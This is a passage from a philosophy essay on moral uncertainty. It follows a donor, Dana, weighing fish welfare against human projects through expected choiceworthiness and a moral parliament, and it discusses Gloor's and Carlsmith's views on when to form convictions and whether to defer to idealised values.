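0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170,

and the 30 would value it at

0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 440.

The river project is worth 175 to the 70 delegates and 490 to the other 30, so both groups prefer it to the lottery and vote for it. Expected choiceworthiness favours the fish if we hold the value of a person fixed across views, and the humans if we hold the value of a fish fixed instead. The parliament chooses the river in both cases, because each delegate compares outcomes by the standards of only one view.

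At a weight of 1, funding the humans instead of the fish loses 800, while at a weight of 0.1, funding the fish instead of the humans loses only 100. Averaging takes this difference into account, but the parliament largely ignores it, which is a weakness if Dana trusts her scale. If she doubts the scale, the river is more attractive, since it does fairly well on both views.

A parliament also limits the influence of extreme views. Suppose Dana thought there was a 1% chance that a fish's suffering matters a hundred times as much as a person's. That view alone would add 1 to the expected weight she gives a fish's suffering, which is three times her present estimate. In the parliament, the view would get one delegate in a hundred.

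But Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament can make inconsistent choices. If three equal groups of delegates rank the projects differently, two thirds may prefer the human project to the river, two thirds the river to the fish, and two thirds the fish to the human project. The winner then depends on which two projects Dana compares. She could avoid this by putting every decision of her life to a single vote, but nobody could work out the result.

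She does not have to settle the matter for this year's gift, because the human project is worth only 40. The fish project comes out ahead under both of her non-zero weights, which together have a 90% chance, so averaging and the parliament agree.

### How early to form convictions

Dana can learn her endpoint from further study only if different runs would end in much the same place. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor calls a person's values under-defined if even complete knowledge of the person would not identify a unique set. He thinks that people make real discoveries through reflection, but that an idea such as "doing good impartially" can be made precise in several defensible ways. Which of them appeals to someone depends partly on that person.

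A person reflecting on their values can follow an open-minded strategy, learning as much as possible before settling anything, or a conservative one, protecting some opinions from change. The protected opinions are convictions in Gloor's sense. Even an open-minded person has to become more conservative eventually, or their reflection will never produce a result.

Someone who has tried to form a view and is still unsure, or who suspects that they do not yet understand the options, has good reason to stay open. History supports some caution, because many intelligent and decent people failed to notice moral catastrophes around them. But Gloor adds that Jeremy Bentham, who called for equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery, got many things right in the late eighteenth century, so people can reach some good answers without ideal conditions.

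Forming a conviction early makes sense for someone who can't help being confident and who understands the rival views well enough to pass for one of their supporters. It also makes sense for someone who fears that during a long reflection they would drift away from a value they care about deeply. Dana has neither reason to form an early conviction about fish, though someone who has campaigned against fish farms for twenty years may have both.

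Gloor thinks other common reasons for settling early or waiting are poor. In his view, people shouldn't settle early just because they think nobody can be wrong about their values if there are no objective moral truths. They also shouldn't put off forming views only because other people's basic intuitions differ from theirs, or because they are waiting for a feeling of arbitrariness to go away. That feeling may never go away unless they practise forming views. His advice about disagreement depends on his rejection of moral realism, since a realist can treat a thoughtful person's disagreement as evidence of a mistake.

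He offers two arguments that no single degree of deference suits everyone. First, people have to make judgement calls to set up a reflection procedure, such as who else will be there and whether to enhance their own minds. If they are qualified to make those calls, they may also be qualified to form some moral convictions. Second, people have more practice with ordinary moral questions than with designing years of experiments on copies of themselves, which they could easily get wrong.

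The argument from judgement calls shows that nobody can be completely open-minded, but some of these calls are much safer than others. For example, deciding to think only after a good night's sleep commits Dana to very little. The argument from experience is more convincing, and how it applies depends on the person and the question. Dana can treat it as settled that a newborn's pain counts fully and still leave open how much a fish's pain counts.

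One of Gloor's readers asks how anyone can safely form convictions while still confused about consciousness, since a better argument might appear later. Gloor replies that having a conviction is little more than being very confident that one won't change one's mind. People with convictions can still listen, and they occasionally turn out to be wrong about themselves.

### Predicting values and choosing them

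Carlsmith claims that a person must at some point choose what to value, not just predict it. On the last day of her thousand years, Dana's extended self has read everything and still has to choose a weight. If her only rule is to value whatever she would value after full reflection, it does not help her, because she is now the person the rule refers to and has no other version of herself to consult.

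This argument is weaker for attitudes that arise without a decision, and Carlsmith allows that desires may arise this way. The extended self might just find that she cares about a fish half as much as about a person. Gloor also thinks that having a strong moral view no longer feels like a choice to people who see their options clearly. Even if the extended self does have to choose, Dana could try to predict that choice and follow it instead of making her own now.

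But following that prediction is also a choice. As Gloor points out, people who leave the question to a reflection procedure make themselves into people who trust the procedure more than their present moral intuitions. Only some people trust it that much. This supports Carlsmith's claim that choice is unavoidable, but weakens it as an objection to deferring. If Dana has to choose either way, she can choose to defer, provided she has a good reason.

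A person may have reason to trust the values she would reach after a year of study. When she has studied moral questions in the past, she has usually felt afterwards that she corrected mistakes by standards she already held. She has no such experience of studying for a thousand years with an unlimited computer, so she has less reason to trust the values she would reach that way. This is consistent with Carlsmith's view, on which people can defer to their idealised values to different degrees.

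Dana's choices also affect the forecast. She now gives a 30% chance to ending with the principle that equal pain counts equally. If she committed herself to it today, the chance might rise to 80%, and her estimate would become

0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.74.

She cannot use 0.74 as a reason to make the commitment, because the commitment itself produces the higher figure. She has to decide on other grounds whether the principle deserves her commitment.

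If nothing outside Dana settles the question, her choice may seem arbitrary. Carlsmith admits he has no full answer, but thinks such a choice differs from picking between identical things because the person is not indifferent. Gloor compares the choice to getting fit. A marathon runner knows that a sprinter is also fit and still wants to be a marathon runner.

The comparison shows that a person can commit to one of several defensible ideals without thinking everyone else is mistaken. It is less reassuring in Dana's case, because any harm from her choice would fall on the fish, while the runner's choice mostly affects the runner. A realist would add that if there is a truth about how much a fish matters, Dana cannot change it by committing to a view. The more likely she thinks realism is, the more reason she has to keep the question open.

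### When to reject a forecast

A person can believe a forecast of their idealised values and still refuse to follow it. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, along with the parts of him that would create it.

The altruist who learns that reading an honest novel would turn him into an egoist can do the same. He has learned only how the novel would change him, and by his present standards he may have no reason to want that change.

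This permission needs limits. A slave-owner who knew that reading the memoirs of former slaves would turn him against slavery could also say he preferred his present values. If disliking the result were enough reason to reject it, people could avoid any argument that might change their prejudices.

The slave-owner and the altruist may differ in what is relevant by their present standards. If the slave-owner believes it is wrong to treat people cruelly without good reason, the memoirs contain facts that matter by that standard. The altruist can ask whether the novel would also show him something he already has reason to care about, such as harm his altruism does to his family. He could find out without reading it if someone who has read it wrote him a page setting out its reasons for egoism.

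If he finds the page persuasive, he should take the forecast seriously. If he doesn't, he has some evidence that the novel persuades people by other means. This isn't proof, because vivid writing can also help people grasp facts they had only half understood. He could also ask whether another equally honest novel would turn egoists back into altruists. If so, the values he ends up with might depend on which book he read last, and neither forecast would be a good reason to change his values.

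Often a forecast comes without reasons. Suppose a reliable forecaster tells Dana that her weight for fish would end at zero, but can't say why. She gives a 50% chance to the change being a correction. If it is a distortion, she would keep her present estimate of 0.33, so her weight for this year's gift is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.17.

The fish project is still worth about 170, compared with 40 for the human project. She should switch only if she is more than about 88% sure that the change would be a correction. She might be that sure if the forecaster added that her extended self had found good evidence that fish feel nothing. If her extended self had only grown bored with animals, she could keep funding the fish project.
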